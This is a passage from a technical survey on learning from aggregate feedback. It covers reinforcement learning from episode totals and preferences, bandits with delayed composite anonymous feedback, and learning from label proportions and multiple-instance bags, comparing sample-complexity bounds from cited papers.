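Good state-action coverage is enough when the agent sees step rewards, because it can learn about each step separately. With only totals, the agent fits step rewards whose sums match the logged totals, then uses them to predict the totals of sequences that may not be in the log. The obvious bound on the prediction error depends on $C_{\text{traj}}$, which would suggest that learning from totals is impractical over long horizons.

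Jia and colleagues prove that $C_{\text{sa}}$ is enough for totals too. Let $f(\tau)$ be the error in the predicted total of episode $\tau$. Their "change of trajectory measure" lemma shows that, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[f(\tau)^2\right] \lesssim H^3\, C_{\text{sa}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{log}}\left[f(\tau)^2\right].$$

The proof relies on the Markov property. Suppose many logged episodes pass through the same state, and the estimated rewards before that state add up to 0.3 too much on some routes and 0.3 too little on others. For every total to be right, the errors after the state would have to sum to −0.3 in the first group and +0.3 in the second. But what happens after the state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so the later errors can't cancel both. If the totals fit well, the accumulated error must therefore be nearly the same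 on every common route into a frequently visited state.

States where this fails must be rare in the log, and a new policy visits them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the log does. Most of the new policy's episodes therefore pass only through states where the accumulated error stays close to a fixed value. In these episodes the error cannot drift, even if the policy combines steps in an order that the log never contains.

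This makes a simple method work. The agent uses half of the log to fit step rewards by least squares, fills in those rewards in the other half, and runs any offline algorithm designed for step rewards. With $K$ logged episodes and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the error in any policy's value is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{K}}.$$

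The log has to cover every policy the algorithm might choose, but a more cautious version of the algorithm only needs the log to cover the best policy.

The guarantee is much weaker for a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is everything written so far, so the last state identifies the whole episode. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this case state-action coverage essentially becomes trajectory coverage. Their result is most useful where many histories lead to the same state, such as when a robot reaches the same position by different routes.

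### The exact price offline

Jia and colleagues assume that returns lie between 0 and 1, and their bound is about $H^3C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If the reward at each step can instead be as high as 1, returns can reach $H$, and an error of 0.01 on the first scale becomes an error of 1 for $H = 100$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon/H$ converts the bound to this larger scale and gives about $H^5C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$.

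*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) improves this to $H^4C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ on the larger scale and proves that no method can do better in general. Its algorithm, OPAC, fits the step rewards and the policy's values together. Among the values that fit the data, it favours low ones, so that a policy doesn't look good merely because the log contains little evidence against it. It then adjusts the policy and repeats. The log needs to cover only the best policy.

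For comparison, Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for learning from step rewards. With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, which is 1% of the maximum return, this works out to about 100 million episodes for totals and 1 million for step rewards, a ratio of $H$. The number of labels is the same, because a million episodes with 100 step rewards each also contain 100 million labels. If a total cost as much to collect as a single step reward, labelling would cost the same in both cases, and the extra expense would come from running 100 times as many episodes.

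Ren and Xie's hard case has one state per step, two actions and $C_{\text{sa}} \le 2$, like the example at the start. The agent has no dynamics to learn and nowhere to explore, and the log covers both actions well. They conclude that the extra factor of $H$ comes entirely from compressing $H$ rewards into one number.

That conclusion needs a qualification. Ren and Xie allow any label between 0 and $H$ that is correct on average, and the opening table shows that the $H^4$ rate requires errors as large as the return. If the label were the sum of independently varying step rewards, least squares would need only about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while step rewards would need $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. Summing the rewards therefore adds one factor of $H$ here, and a label noisier than the sum adds another. The headline ratio is smaller than $H^2$ because the $H^3$ bound for step rewards comes from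 harder problems.

### Exploring with flexible models

Chen and colleagues study the case where the agent has to collect its own data and its rewards may follow any function from a given class, such as those a neural network can represent. Their bound depends on coverability, $C_{\text{cov}}$, which is the state-action coverage that the best possible log would provide for all policies at once. Coverability is never more than $SA$ and can be much smaller. If chance alone determines the next state, it is at most $A$, however many states there are.

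In each round, the algorithm looks for a reward function and a value function that fit the past totals and are consistent with each other, favouring pairs that predict a high return. It then follows the resulting policy for the first $h$ steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, once for each $h$ from 1 to $H$. For returns between 0 and 1 and function classes with about $d$ parameters, it needs around $C_{\text{cov}}\,dH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. This is about $H$ times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards, which matches the $H$ runs in each round.

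It would be simpler to fit the rewards first and then explore as if they were correct, but Chen and colleagues show that this can fail forever. In their example, an episode has two steps. The first action makes no difference, and the second is either left or right. The agent considers two reward functions:

| | First step | Second step, left | Second step, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
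| Rival rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

An episode that ends with "right" totals 0.39 under both reward functions. If the agent has only tried "right", it can't tell the functions apart and may fit the rival. Under the rival rewards "right" is the better action, so the agent keeps choosing it and loses 0.01 per episode. Its exploration method is optimistic only among values that agree with the rewards it has already fixed.

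The joint method avoids this problem. The true rewards give "left" a value of 0.40, and the rival gives no action more than 0.39, so the agent tries "left" once the data rule out inflated values. It sees a total of 0.40 instead of the 0.38 that the rival predicts, and discards the rival. Fitting first is safe in Jia and colleagues' offline setting because a log with good coverage already includes both actions.

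### When totals need exponentially many episodes

In Chen and colleagues' two-step problem from the first section, the price of totals is exponential because the useful part of the rewards cancels. The agent first picks a direction $a$, a vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, from a large fixed set. The next state simply records that choice. A hidden direction $v$ determines the rewards:

$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\max(a^\top v - b,\, 0) + a^\top v + 1\right], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 - a^\top v\right]$$

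An agent that sees $r_2$ gets a noisy measurement of $a^\top v$ in every episode. It can work out $v$ from measurements in different directions, much as in linear regression. But in the total, the two $a^\top v$ terms cancel, leaving

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\max(a^\top v - b,\, 0) + 2\right].$$

This equals 2/3 unless $a$ is very close to $v$. For $d = 100$ and $b = 0.7$, the set can contain more than 100 billion directions, spaced far enough apart that every wrong one gives an average total of 0.667 and only the right one gives 0.767. The agent can't tell from a wrong guess where to look next, so it has to search.

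This doesn't contradict the positive results, because coverability is also exponential in this problem. Each first action leads to its own state, and no log of reasonable size could cover them all. The step-reward learner succeeds without covering them because the linear part of the rewards lets it generalise from a few directions to the rest. The total removes that linear part. In a linear MDP, the sum of linear rewards is also linear, so the agent can still generalise. Offline, a log with a small $C_{\text{sa}}$ for the best policy would include the right direction often enough for the learner to detect its higher total.

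### The bounds on one scale

The table converts each result into the number of episodes needed for an average loss of $\varepsilon$, with returns between 0 and $H$. It omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Returns in the paper | With totals | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial losses, known dynamics (Lancewicki and Mansour) | 0 to $H$ | $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
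| Random rewards, unknown dynamics, many episodes (Zhang and colleagues) | 0 to $H$ | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Linear MDPs (Cassel and colleagues) | 0 to $H$ | $d^5H^7/\varepsilon^2$ | $d^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Logged data (Jia and colleagues) | 0 to 1 | $H^5C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ | At least $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Logged data (Ren and Xie) | 0 to $H$ | $H^4C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ | At least $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
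| General function classes (Chen and colleagues) | 0 to 1 | $H^5C_{\text{cov}}\,d/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4C_{\text{cov}}\,d/\varepsilon^2$ |

The figures for totals from Lancewicki and Mansour, Zhang and colleagues, and Ren and Xie match lower bounds. The others are upper bounds and may overstate the extra data required. All the figures depend on the return being a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that the data required can become exponential in $H$ under an all-success rule.

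### Preferences between episodes

Replacing totals with preferences changes little in these algorithms. Ren and Xie fit the rewards by logistic regression instead of least squares and leave the rest of OPAC unchanged. The main term of their bound depends on $H$ and coverage as before, but is multiplied by a constant that depends on the preference model.

That constant can be enormous. Jia and colleagues' error bound for preferences includes a factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible return. The factor is about 7 for $V = 1$ and about 5 billion for $V = 10$. They attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model rather than to their proof. Under that model, an episode that is 10 points worse wins only about one in 22,000 comparisons. The agent can hardly tell a gap of 10 points from a gap of 12 until it has seen several such wins.

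Because preferences depend only on differences in return, an optimistic agent could raise all its return estimates equally without contradicting any data. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues compare each exploratory episode with one from the reference policy and are optimistic only about the difference. Their bound then has the same dependence on $H$ and coverability as the bound for learning from totals.

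Computation is a separate obstacle. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2024) gives an algorithm for linear MDPs that runs in polynomial time and has near-optimal regret. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) also explore by randomisation, and reduce the number of questions by collecting pairs of episodes in batches and asking only about the most informative pairs.

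## What if rewards from several actions arrive late and mixed together?

Many real scores come without a record of the steps they cover, unlike the scores discussed so far. A company that runs several advertisements in one week may see sales rise on Friday without knowing which advertisement brought in each customer. A patient's blood glucose reflects the combined effects of all the medicines taken over the past few days.

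Researchers have studied this problem mostly in bandits, which have no states. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks one of $K$ options, called arms, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. (In this section, $K$ is the number of arms, not episodes.) Regret is measured against always picking the best arm, and an arm's gap $\Delta$ is how much less it earns per round, on average, than the best arm.

### From late rewards to mixed ones

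Delay is the mildest complication. If each reward arrives late but is labeled with the action that produced it, the learner mostly just has to wait. Without the label, the feedback is anonymous, and the learner has to guess which action produced the reward. With aggregation, the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in a round, so it doesn't know how many rewards the sum contains. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gave the first algorithms for delay, anonymity and aggregation together. Rewards can also be composite, meaning the reward from a single action arrives in parts over several rounds.

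Suppose advertisement A earns 0.8 each time it runs and B earns 0.4. Half of each reward arrives immediately and the other half arrives one round later.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Observed | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| In blocks | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Observed | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

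A learner that alternates between A and B sees 0.6 in every round after the first, with 0.4 coming from A and 0.2 from B. It would see the same totals in those rounds if B were the better advertisement.

When the learner plays the arms in blocks, only the round after a switch mixes rewards from the two arms. In general, if every reward arrives in full within $d$ rounds, everything the learner sees after the first $d$ rounds of a block comes from the current arm. Playing one arm for longer than the delay therefore lets the learner tell which arm produced those later rewards.

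The learner can keep the mixed rounds. The averages over the two blocks are 0.7 and 0.45, off by 0.1 and 0.05 but in the right order. With blocks of 100 rounds, the errors shrink to 0.004 and 0.002, because reward leaks only across the edges of a block, however long the block is. Garg and Akash (2019), in *Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback*, prove that the error is at most the number of rounds over which a reward spreads, divided by the length of the block.

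*Stochastic Submodular Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2023) notes that all the work it covers on composite anonymous feedback relies on repeating actions, which is unnecessary when feedback is labelled with the action that produced it. A learner with only a fixed log of alternating advertisements can't repeat them. Pike-Burke and colleagues call credit assignment hopeless for such a passive learner unless it has more information about how the data arose.

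### Eliminating arms in phases

Pike-Burke and colleagues' algorithm plays long blocks and drops arms as soon as they look clearly worse. It starts with a tolerance of $\varepsilon_1 = 1/2$ and repeats four steps.

1. It plays each surviving arm in one block, until the arm has $n_m$ plays in total after phase $m$.
2. It averages everything that arrived during each arm's blocks, and drops any arm whose average is more than $\varepsilon_m$ below the best.
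3. It halves the tolerance.
4. It plays one surviving arm for a "bridge period" and ignores what arrives, so that rewards from dropped arms can drain away.

The number of plays is

$$n_m = C_1\,\frac{\log(T\varepsilon_m^2)}{\varepsilon_m^2} + C_2\,\frac{m\,\bar d}{\varepsilon_m},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average delay and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The first term is what a learner without delays would need to tell arms apart to within $\varepsilon_m$. The second dilutes the leaks. A play $s$ rounds before the end of a block leaks out if its delay is longer than $s$, and adding up these probabilities gives at most $\bar d$ leaked rewards per block on average. After $m$ blocks, the leaks can shift an arm's average by about $m\bar d/n_m$, which has to stay below the tolerance.

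The extra regret is additive because the gap cancels. An arm with gap $\Delta$ stays in play until the tolerance is about as small as $\Delta$, so the delay adds roughly $m\bar d/\Delta$ plays of that arm. Each of those plays adds $\Delta$ to the regret, for a total of about $m\bar d$. With an average delay of 50, an arm that is worse by 0.1 gets about 500 extra plays per phase, and one that is worse by 0.01 gets about 5,000. Ignoring constants, each arm adds about 50 to the regret per phase.

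The number of phases $m$ adds a logarithmic factor, but knowing a limit on the delay can remove it. If blocks are longer than the maximum delay, any reward carried over from earlier blocks comes from the arm played just before, which has passed the same test as the current arm. The two arms therefore have similar average rewards, so the reward carried into a block nearly makes up for the reward that arrives after it ends. Total regret is then about $\sqrt{KT\log K} + K\bar d$, which matches the worst-case rate for labelled feedback up to logarithmic factors.

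In exchange, the learner has to know the average delay, or an upper bound on it, to set the length of its blocks. Algorithms for labelled feedback don't need to know this. The constants are also worse. In a simulation with two arms and 250,000 rounds, one version of the algorithm used the variance of the delay to set its blocks. When delays were exponentially distributed with a mean of 50, that variance was 2,500, and the algorithm had only just dropped the worse arm when the run ended.

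*Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2024) carries the same analysis over to learners that compare two arms at a time.

### A wrapper for losses that change over time

Permanently dropping an arm is risky if an adversary sets the losses, because a bad arm may later become the best. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2022) instead puts a wrapper around a standard bandit algorithm. The adversary fixes every loss in advance and may spread each one in any way over the current round and the next $d$ rounds. Three of the researchers published a first version in 2018, and the 2022 paper corrects a mistake in its proof.

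1. The standard algorithm draws an arm, and the wrapper plays it for at least $2d+1$ rounds.
2. The wrapper adds up the losses it observed in the last $d+1$ rounds of the block, which all come from this arm, and divides the sum by $2d+1$.
3. It gives the result to the standard algorithm as if it were the loss of a single round. The algorithm updates its probabilities and draws the next arm.

Dividing the sum by $2d+1$ keeps the result between 0 and 1, because the sum contains pieces of at most $2d+1$ losses, each no larger than 1. For $d = 10$, the divisor is 21. Bounding each observation separately by its maximum of $d+1$ would give a divisor of $(d+1)^2$, or 121, which would shrink the differences between arms and raise the regret.

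An adversary that knew when blocks began could put the large losses in their early rounds, which the wrapper ignores. The wrapper therefore ends each block at a random time. For $d = 10$, blocks last at least 21 rounds and about 56 on average. The standard algorithm must also change its probabilities only slightly at each update, so that the exact end of a block matters little.

A standard algorithm has a regret of about $\sqrt{KN}$ after $N$ updates. Here it makes one update per block, for about $T/(d+1)$ updates in total. Each update stands for about $d+1$ rounds, so the resulting regret is about $(d+1)\sqrt{KT/(d+1)} = \sqrt{(d+1)KT}$.

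No algorithm can improve on the wrapper by more than a logarithmic factor. The adversary can hold back the losses of $d+1$ rounds and release them as a single sum, much like an episode total. The learner can infer from this sum only the average loss of the mix of arms it played. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that any learner facing such an adversary is in effect solving a linear bandit problem with $T/(d+1)$ rounds, which has a lower bound of about $\sqrt{KT/(d+1)}$. Multiplying this bound by the $d+1$ rounds in each stretch gives the same rate as the wrapper's.

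The table compares the rates for 10 arms, a million rounds, an average delay of 50 and a maximum delay of 100, without constants and logarithms.

| Feedback | Random rewards | Adversarial losses |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | $\sqrt{KT}$ = 3,200 | $\sqrt{KT}$ = 3,200 |
| Late, with labels | $\sqrt{KT} + K\bar d$ = 3,700 | $\sqrt{(d+K)T}$ = 10,500 |
| Late, anonymous sums | $\sqrt{KT} + K\bar d$ = 3,700 | $\sqrt{(d+1)KT}$ = 31,800 |

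Not knowing which action produced each reward barely increases regret when rewards are random, but triples it here when an adversary sets the losses. With random rewards, each arm's average stays the same, so the learner can play arms in long blocks and combine all its data on each one. When the losses can change, the learner has to keep re-checking its choice, and long blocks give it fewer chances to do so.

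### When the delay is unknown

A learner that doesn't know the delay can make each block longer than the last. *Adaptive Algorithms for Multi-armed Bandit with Composite and Anonymous Feedback* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2020) suggests, for example, giving an arm's $k$th block $k^2$ rounds. After 10 blocks, the arm has 385 plays and 10 blocks' worth of leaks, or about one block's worth for every 38 plays. After 100 blocks, there is about one for every 3,400 plays. With random rewards, regret still grows only with $\log T$, plus a constant that depends on the delays. In simulations, this method beat the phased algorithm of Pike-Burke and colleagues, even though that algorithm was given the delays.

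Longer blocks don't help if the delay depends on the reward and some rewards never arrive. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, studies reports that identify the arm but not the round, as when a verification service confirms a model's correct and incorrect predictions at different speeds. If an arm succeeds half the time, reports its failures at once and never reports its successes, its reports average 0, though its true average is 0.5. Han's algorithm counts every missing reward as 1 until it arrives, which gives the correct average for this arm. For other arms it overestimates the average, but the learner then keeps playing the arm and discovers that the average is lower.

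Even so, in some cases no amount of data can show which arm is better. Suppose two arms each leave 10% of their outcomes unreported, and their reported outcomes look identical. If the unreported outcomes are all successes for one arm and all failures for the other, the arms differ by 0.1 per round.

### When delays and losses react to the learner

The random block ends protect the wrapper only if the adversary fixes the delays in advance. An adversary that reacts to the learner's choices can detect when a new block has begun. Wang and colleagues tested this on ad-click records. Their simulated adversary delayed the reward by the full $d$ rounds when the learner had picked the best arm at least $3d$ times in a row, and by one round otherwise. The wrapper's regret grew in proportion to $T$. Their own method, which uses slowly growing blocks, has a regret of about $T^{2/3}$ against such an adversary.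 For a million rounds, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$.

Wan, Sun and Zhang (2022), in *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback*, prove that $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate, even if only the delays react to the learner's choices. In their construction, the adversary moves part of each loss into the next round so that the learner observes the same loss whichever arm it picks. Repeatedly picking the best arm uses up the held-over loss, so the adversary occasionally has to adjust its scheme, and the learner gets information only from those adjustments.

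If the losses can also depend on the learner's past choices, no learner can guarantee low ordinary regret. In an example from Wan and colleagues, the adversary secretly chooses one of two arms as the good one. In odd rounds, the good arm has a loss of 0 and the bad arm has a loss of 1, but the loss arrives one round late. In even rounds, both arms have the same loss, which depends on the learner's previous choice.

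| Choice in the odd round | True loss, odd round | True loss, even round | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good arm | 0 | 1 | 0, then 1 |
| Bad arm | 1 | 0 | 0, then 1 |

The learner sees 0, 1, 0, 1 whatever it does, so it can't do better than guess. On average it picks the bad arm in half of the odd rounds, so its regret is at least $T/4$.

But the learner hasn't really lost anything here, since every pair of rounds costs 1 in total whichever arm it picks. Ordinary regret compares its losses with a strange alternative, in which it switches to the good arm in odd rounds while the adversary goes on reacting to the choices it originally made. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, had already criticised this comparison. They point out that a learner can achieve low regret by repeating an action that makes every option equally terrible. They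 propose policy regret, which asks what would have happened if the learner had played one arm $y$ from the start:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) \;-\; \min_{y}\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(y,\dots,y)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss in round $t$, which may depend on all the actions so far. In the example above, every learner has a policy regret of zero.

Policy regret can also be impossible to control, because an adversary could punish the learner forever for its first action, which it chose without any data. Arora and colleagues therefore assume bounded memory, meaning that each loss depends only on the current action and the previous $m$. The block argument then works again, because once the learner has held an arm for more than $m$ rounds, its losses are the same as if it had always played that arm. Wan and colleagues use blocks longer than both $m$ and $d$ and achieve a policy regret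 of about $\max(m,d)\,K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

### From arms to states

Part of this also applies to agents that work in episodes. If complaints about an agent's work arrive days later and can't be matched to episodes, its developer can treat the policy as an arm and judge it only after keeping it unchanged for longer than the delay. The developer learns how good the policy is, but not which steps were responsible. The regret bounds are of little use for choosing among policies this way, because they grow with the number of arms and there are usually far too many policies.

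An agent that clicks "buy" twenty times within an episode doesn't get twenty measurements of the same decision, because the first click changes the state. *Influential Bandits* (2025) partly models this by letting each arm change the later rewards of the others. A more general approach is to treat the last $m$ actions as the state, but Arora and colleagues note that the number of states then grows exponentially with $m$. With 10 arms and a memory of six rounds, there are a million states.

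Episode totals, unlike anonymous sums, come with a log of the steps, so the learner can use regression instead of repeating actions. Regression still assumes that the episode's score is the sum of the rewards from its steps.

Gao, Lai and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times*. Their example is HeartSteps, a phone app that decides five times a day whether to suggest some physical activity. Each day's five decisions form a bag with a single reward, the user's commitment to being active, which a daily survey measures. The decisions affect one another. A suggestion may prompt a walk, but users who receive too many tend to stop using the app, and this effect carries over to later days. The value of the fifth suggestion therefore depends on the first four, and sending all five every day would show only their combined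 effect.

Gao and colleagues solve this by constructing a state from the past observations that still matter for future rewards. They identify these observations using a graph, drawn by experts, of what causes what. For HeartSteps, they are the previous day's reward and app use, the day's earlier suggestions, the user's step count in the half hour after each one, and the step count just before the current decision. The algorithm gives the first four decisions a reward of zero and the fifth the whole daily reward, then works backwards to estimate the long-term value of each choice. The step counts are especially useful because they show, hours before the reward arrives, whether a suggestion worked.

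The researchers tested this in 252-day simulations built from data from 42 real users. They compared it with a bandit that maximised the step count after each suggestion, a method that treated each day as a separate episode, and one that fixed all five decisions in the morning. The new method earned the most reward in six of seven versions of the simulation, including three that violated the experts' graph. In the other version, suggestions helped so much that sending them almost every time was close to optimal, and the bandit and the day-by-day method did about as well as the new method.

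## What does supervised learning from bags of examples show?

Supervised learning has a similar problem when labels describe groups of examples. An election office publishes each district's vote shares but not individual ballots, and an analyst may want to predict how individual people vote. Similarly, Apple and Google tell advertisers how many purchases followed a batch of clicks, but not which clicks led to them. The examples in these problems don't affect one another and no agent chooses them, so it is easier to work out how much can be learned from one group score.

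In learning from label proportions, the learner sees the features of every example in a bag, but only the proportion of the bag's labels that are positive. It has to predict the labels of individual examples.

### Matching the proportions

The most common method, proportion matching, trains a model so that its average prediction over each bag is close to the bag's share of positives. With squared error, it minimises

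$$\sum_{\text{bags}} \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i) - \alpha\right)^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of examples in a bag, $h(x_i)$ is the predicted probability that example $i$ is positive, and $\alpha$ is the bag's share of positives. Efroni and colleagues' regression on episode totals does the same thing with a table of step rewards in place of the model $h$.

*On Learning from Label Proportions* (Yu, Choromanski and colleagues, 2014) proves that the number of bags needed to predict the shares in new bags grows only with the logarithm of the bag size. But a model that predicts shares well can still predict single examples badly. If every bag is half positive, a model that gets every label wrong still matches every bag's share. Purer bags limit these errors. If 90% of the examples in each bag have the same label, a model that matches every share can get at most 20% of the examples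 wrong, and the paper shows that the error can reach 20%.

*Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances* (Singh, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a subtler version of this problem in random bags, using a model that always predicts 0.5. Suppose the labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model's average squared error on single examples is 1/12, or about 0.083. In a random bag of $k$ examples, high and low labels mostly cancel, so the average label is close to 0.5 and the average squared error is only $1/(12k)$. For bags of 100, that is about 0.00083. The model looks 100 times better on bags than on single examples, even though it ignores the features.

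In Singh and colleagues' example, the labels are pure chance, so no model could do better than the constant one. If the features determined every label exactly, the constant model would have the same two errors, but a perfect model would have zero error. A small bag error therefore means little until you compare it with the bag error of a constant prediction. Singh and colleagues also prove that, with enough random bags, a model's error on single examples is at most $16k$ times its error on bags, unless the error on examples is already below a chosen threshold.

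### Turning a bag label into example labels

Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, give each example an artificial label that is correct on average. Suppose 30% of all examples are positive and a bag of 10 contains 5 positives. For any one member, the other nine should contain 2.7 positives on average, which leaves 2.3 for the member itself. In general, the artificial label is

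$$\tilde y = k\alpha - (k-1)p,$$

where $p$ is the overall share of positives. The learner then trains on $\tilde y\,\ell(h(x),1) + (1-\tilde y)\,\ell(h(x),0)$, where $\ell$ is whatever loss it would have used with ordinary labels. No real example has a label of 2.3, but the surpluses and shortfalls of the other nine members average out over many bags. The method works with almost any model and loss.

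The drawback is that the artificial label is noisy, because it includes the random variation of all the other members of the bag. This variation contributes a standard deviation of about 1.4 for a bag of 10 and 4.6 for a bag of 100. Lancewicki and Mansour's estimates for episodes have a similar weakness, since each includes the losses from other steps. The 2023 guarantee requires about $k$ times as many labels for bags of $k$ examples as a learner would need for single examples.

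### What one bag label is worth

*Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) removes that extra factor of $k$ for squared error. It compares each bag's label with the model's predictions for that bag, instead of with the overall average.

Let $e = y - h(x)$ be the model's error on one example. Its expected square is the variance of $e$ plus the square of its mean. In a random bag the $k$ errors are independent, so their sum has $k$ times the variance of a single error. The learner can therefore estimate the expected squared error on single examples from

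$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(y_i - h(x_i)\big) - k(p - \bar h)\right)^2 + (p - \bar h)^2,$$

where $\bar h$ is the model's average prediction over all the data. The individual labels $y_i$ enter only through their sum, which the learner knows. For the model that always predicts 0.5, the formula gives 1/12 on average whatever the bag size, which is the right answer.

Suppose one of the candidate models gives the true probabilities (the "realizable" case), and the goal is an expected loss within $\beta$ of the best. Busa-Fekete and colleagues show that about $k/\beta$ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can succeed with fewer in the hardest cases. Each bag contains $k$ examples, so this is about $1/\beta$ bags. Learning with a label for every example also takes about $1/\beta$ labels, so one bag label is roughly as useful as one example label, whatever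 the bag size.

For $\beta = 0.01$ and bags of 100, both learners need about 100 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the bags contain 10,000 examples, and labelling each one separately would reduce the error to about 0.0001. Summing the labels therefore sacrifices accuracy if the individual labels are already available, but it is a good choice for anyone who pays per label and has plenty of unlabelled examples.

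To see why the bag size cancels, suppose two models predict the same share of positives overall but typically differ by 0.2 on a single example. The random variation in a single label is up to 0.5. In a bag of 100, the differences partly cancel and total about 2, while the random variation totals about 5. The ratio is 0.4 in both cases, so a bag label separates the two models about as well as a single label does. Similarly, in the earlier episode with 100 independent choices, learning from totals with independent errors required more episodes than learning from step rewards, but no more labels.

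A bag label can be much more informative if the models disagree about the overall share of positive examples. If one model's predictions are 0.1 higher on every example, the differences don't cancel, and in a bag of 100 they add up to 10. One bag label is then about as informative as 100 single labels. Totals are much better for estimating how often examples are positive than for identifying which ones are.

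The matching lower bound in the 2025 paper covers only bags of at least about $1/\beta$ examples, although an earlier bound by other researchers covers more cases with slightly worse logarithmic factors. If no candidate model is exactly right, about $1/\beta^2$ bags are enough, which is again the usual rate for single labels. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2025) extends these rates to many other losses and to more than two classes. With several classes, knowing how many examples of each class a bag contains helps a lot. If the classes are numbers and the learner sees only their sum, the bound on its excess loss grows with the square of the number of classes.

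The improvement also held in experiments, where Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained neural networks on four data sets with bags of up to 512 examples. Their 2025 method was the most accurate at every bag size, and the alternatives, including proportion matching and the 2023 method, did far worse once the bags were large enough.

### When bags are not random

These results assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and assigned to bags at random. The formula for the bag loss depends directly on this assumption. If every member of a bag had the same error, the sum would have $k^2$ times the variance of a single error, and the formula would overstate the single-error variance by a factor of $k$. If the errors in each bag always cancelled, the formula would give zero even for a model that was wrong about every example.

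Real bags are rarely random, since neighbours tend to vote alike and advertisers group clicks by campaign. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) find in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* that methods designed for random bags do worse when similar examples share a bag. Their method assumes only that the labels in a bag are independent given the features of all its members. It matches the share of positives and the share of pairs, triples and so on with each combination of labels.

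In a bag of two examples with one positive, a model that predicts 0.5 for each example matches the share of positives, and so does a model that predicts 1 and 0. But the bag contains no pair in which both examples are positive, and the first model gives such a pair a probability of 0.25. Matching the share of such pairs too therefore favours the second model. It can't show which example is positive, because predictions of 0 and 1 fit equally well. Ma and colleagues prove that using more combinations never enlarges the set of best-fitting models, but they don't prove that only the right model remains.

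### Bags with one bad member

In multiple-instance learning, a bag is labelled positive if at least one member is positive and negative otherwise, which gives the learner even less information than a share would. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the Multiple-Instance Problem with Axis-Parallel Rectangles*, introduce the problem with a locksmith who has to work out what shape of key opens a supply room. The staff hand over whole key chains, each with at least one key that works, but don't say which key it is. The real application was drug design, where a molecule can bend into many shapes and a laboratory test shows whether it binds to its target but not which shape binds. In tests on musk odours, algorithms that ignored this ambiguity performed very poorly, and the best algorithm tried to identify the responsible shapes.

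A bag is labeled positive if it has at least one positive member, so a negative label means that every member is negative, but a positive label doesn't reveal which members are positive. *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai, 1998) shows that if the members are independent, learning from bags is no harder than learning from individually labeled examples when only the negative ones are sometimes mislabeled. Suppose the learner takes one random member from each bag and gives it the bag's label. Positive members are always labeled correctly, while negative members are mislabeled whenever their bag contains a positive, which happens equally often for every negative member. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) point out that every problem known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels is also known to be efficiently learnable with this kind of noise.

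The mistakes can still be very common. *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2016) relates them to $\gamma$, the lowest rate at which any negative example appears in a negative bag. The number of examples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows with $1/(\varepsilon\gamma)$, up to logarithmic factors. If a bag's $k$ members are drawn independently, $\gamma = q^{k-1}$, where $q$ is the share of examples that are negative.

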